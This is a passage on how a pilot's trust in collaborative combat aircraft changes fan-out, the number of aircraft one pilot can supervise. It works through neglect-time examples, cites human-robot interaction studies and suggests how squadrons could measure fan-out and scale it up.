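A pilot's trust in the CCAs affects fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who do not trust a robot step in much sooner, so the robot's neglect time in practice depends on its operator as well as on its abilities. The CCA that does well for 60 seconds and then needs a 15-second order has a fan-out of 5. If the pilot also makes two five-second checks in that minute, the aircraft takes up 25 seconds of the pilot's time in every 75, and fan-out falls to 3. If the pilot instead leaves the aircraft alone for only 20 seconds before each new order, fan-out falls to 2.3.

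The standard fan-out formula leaves this out. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) criticize it for assuming that operators switch between robots only when performance requires it, and for ignoring false alarms. A distrustful pilot in effect produces false alarms by treating a healthy aircraft as if it needs help. Scielzo and Lin, who simulated an F-16 with four CCAs, warn that distrust can lead to micromanagement.

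Too much trust inflates the estimate of how many aircraft a pilot can supervise. If the pilot leaves each CCA alone for 90 seconds when it performs to standard for only 60, the formula gives a fan-out of 7, but each aircraft spends 30 seconds in every 105 below standard. Exercises should therefore record how well each aircraft performs while the pilot is attending to others, as well as how many CCAs the pilot is willing to direct.

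Some checking is worth the time because it shortens the waits caused by unnoticed problems. In the example, 15 seconds of waiting reduced fan-out from 5 to 3, as did two five-second checks. If the checks removed all that waiting, the pilot could supervise three aircraft either way, and checking would be better wherever an unnoticed problem could kill someone.

Fan-out will therefore change with the software and with the pilot's experience of it. After a major update, even one that makes the CCAs more reliable, a careful pilot will check them more often for a while and so be able to supervise fewer. Squadrons could then start each pilot with one or two aircraft and add more as the pilot learns which checks are safe to drop.
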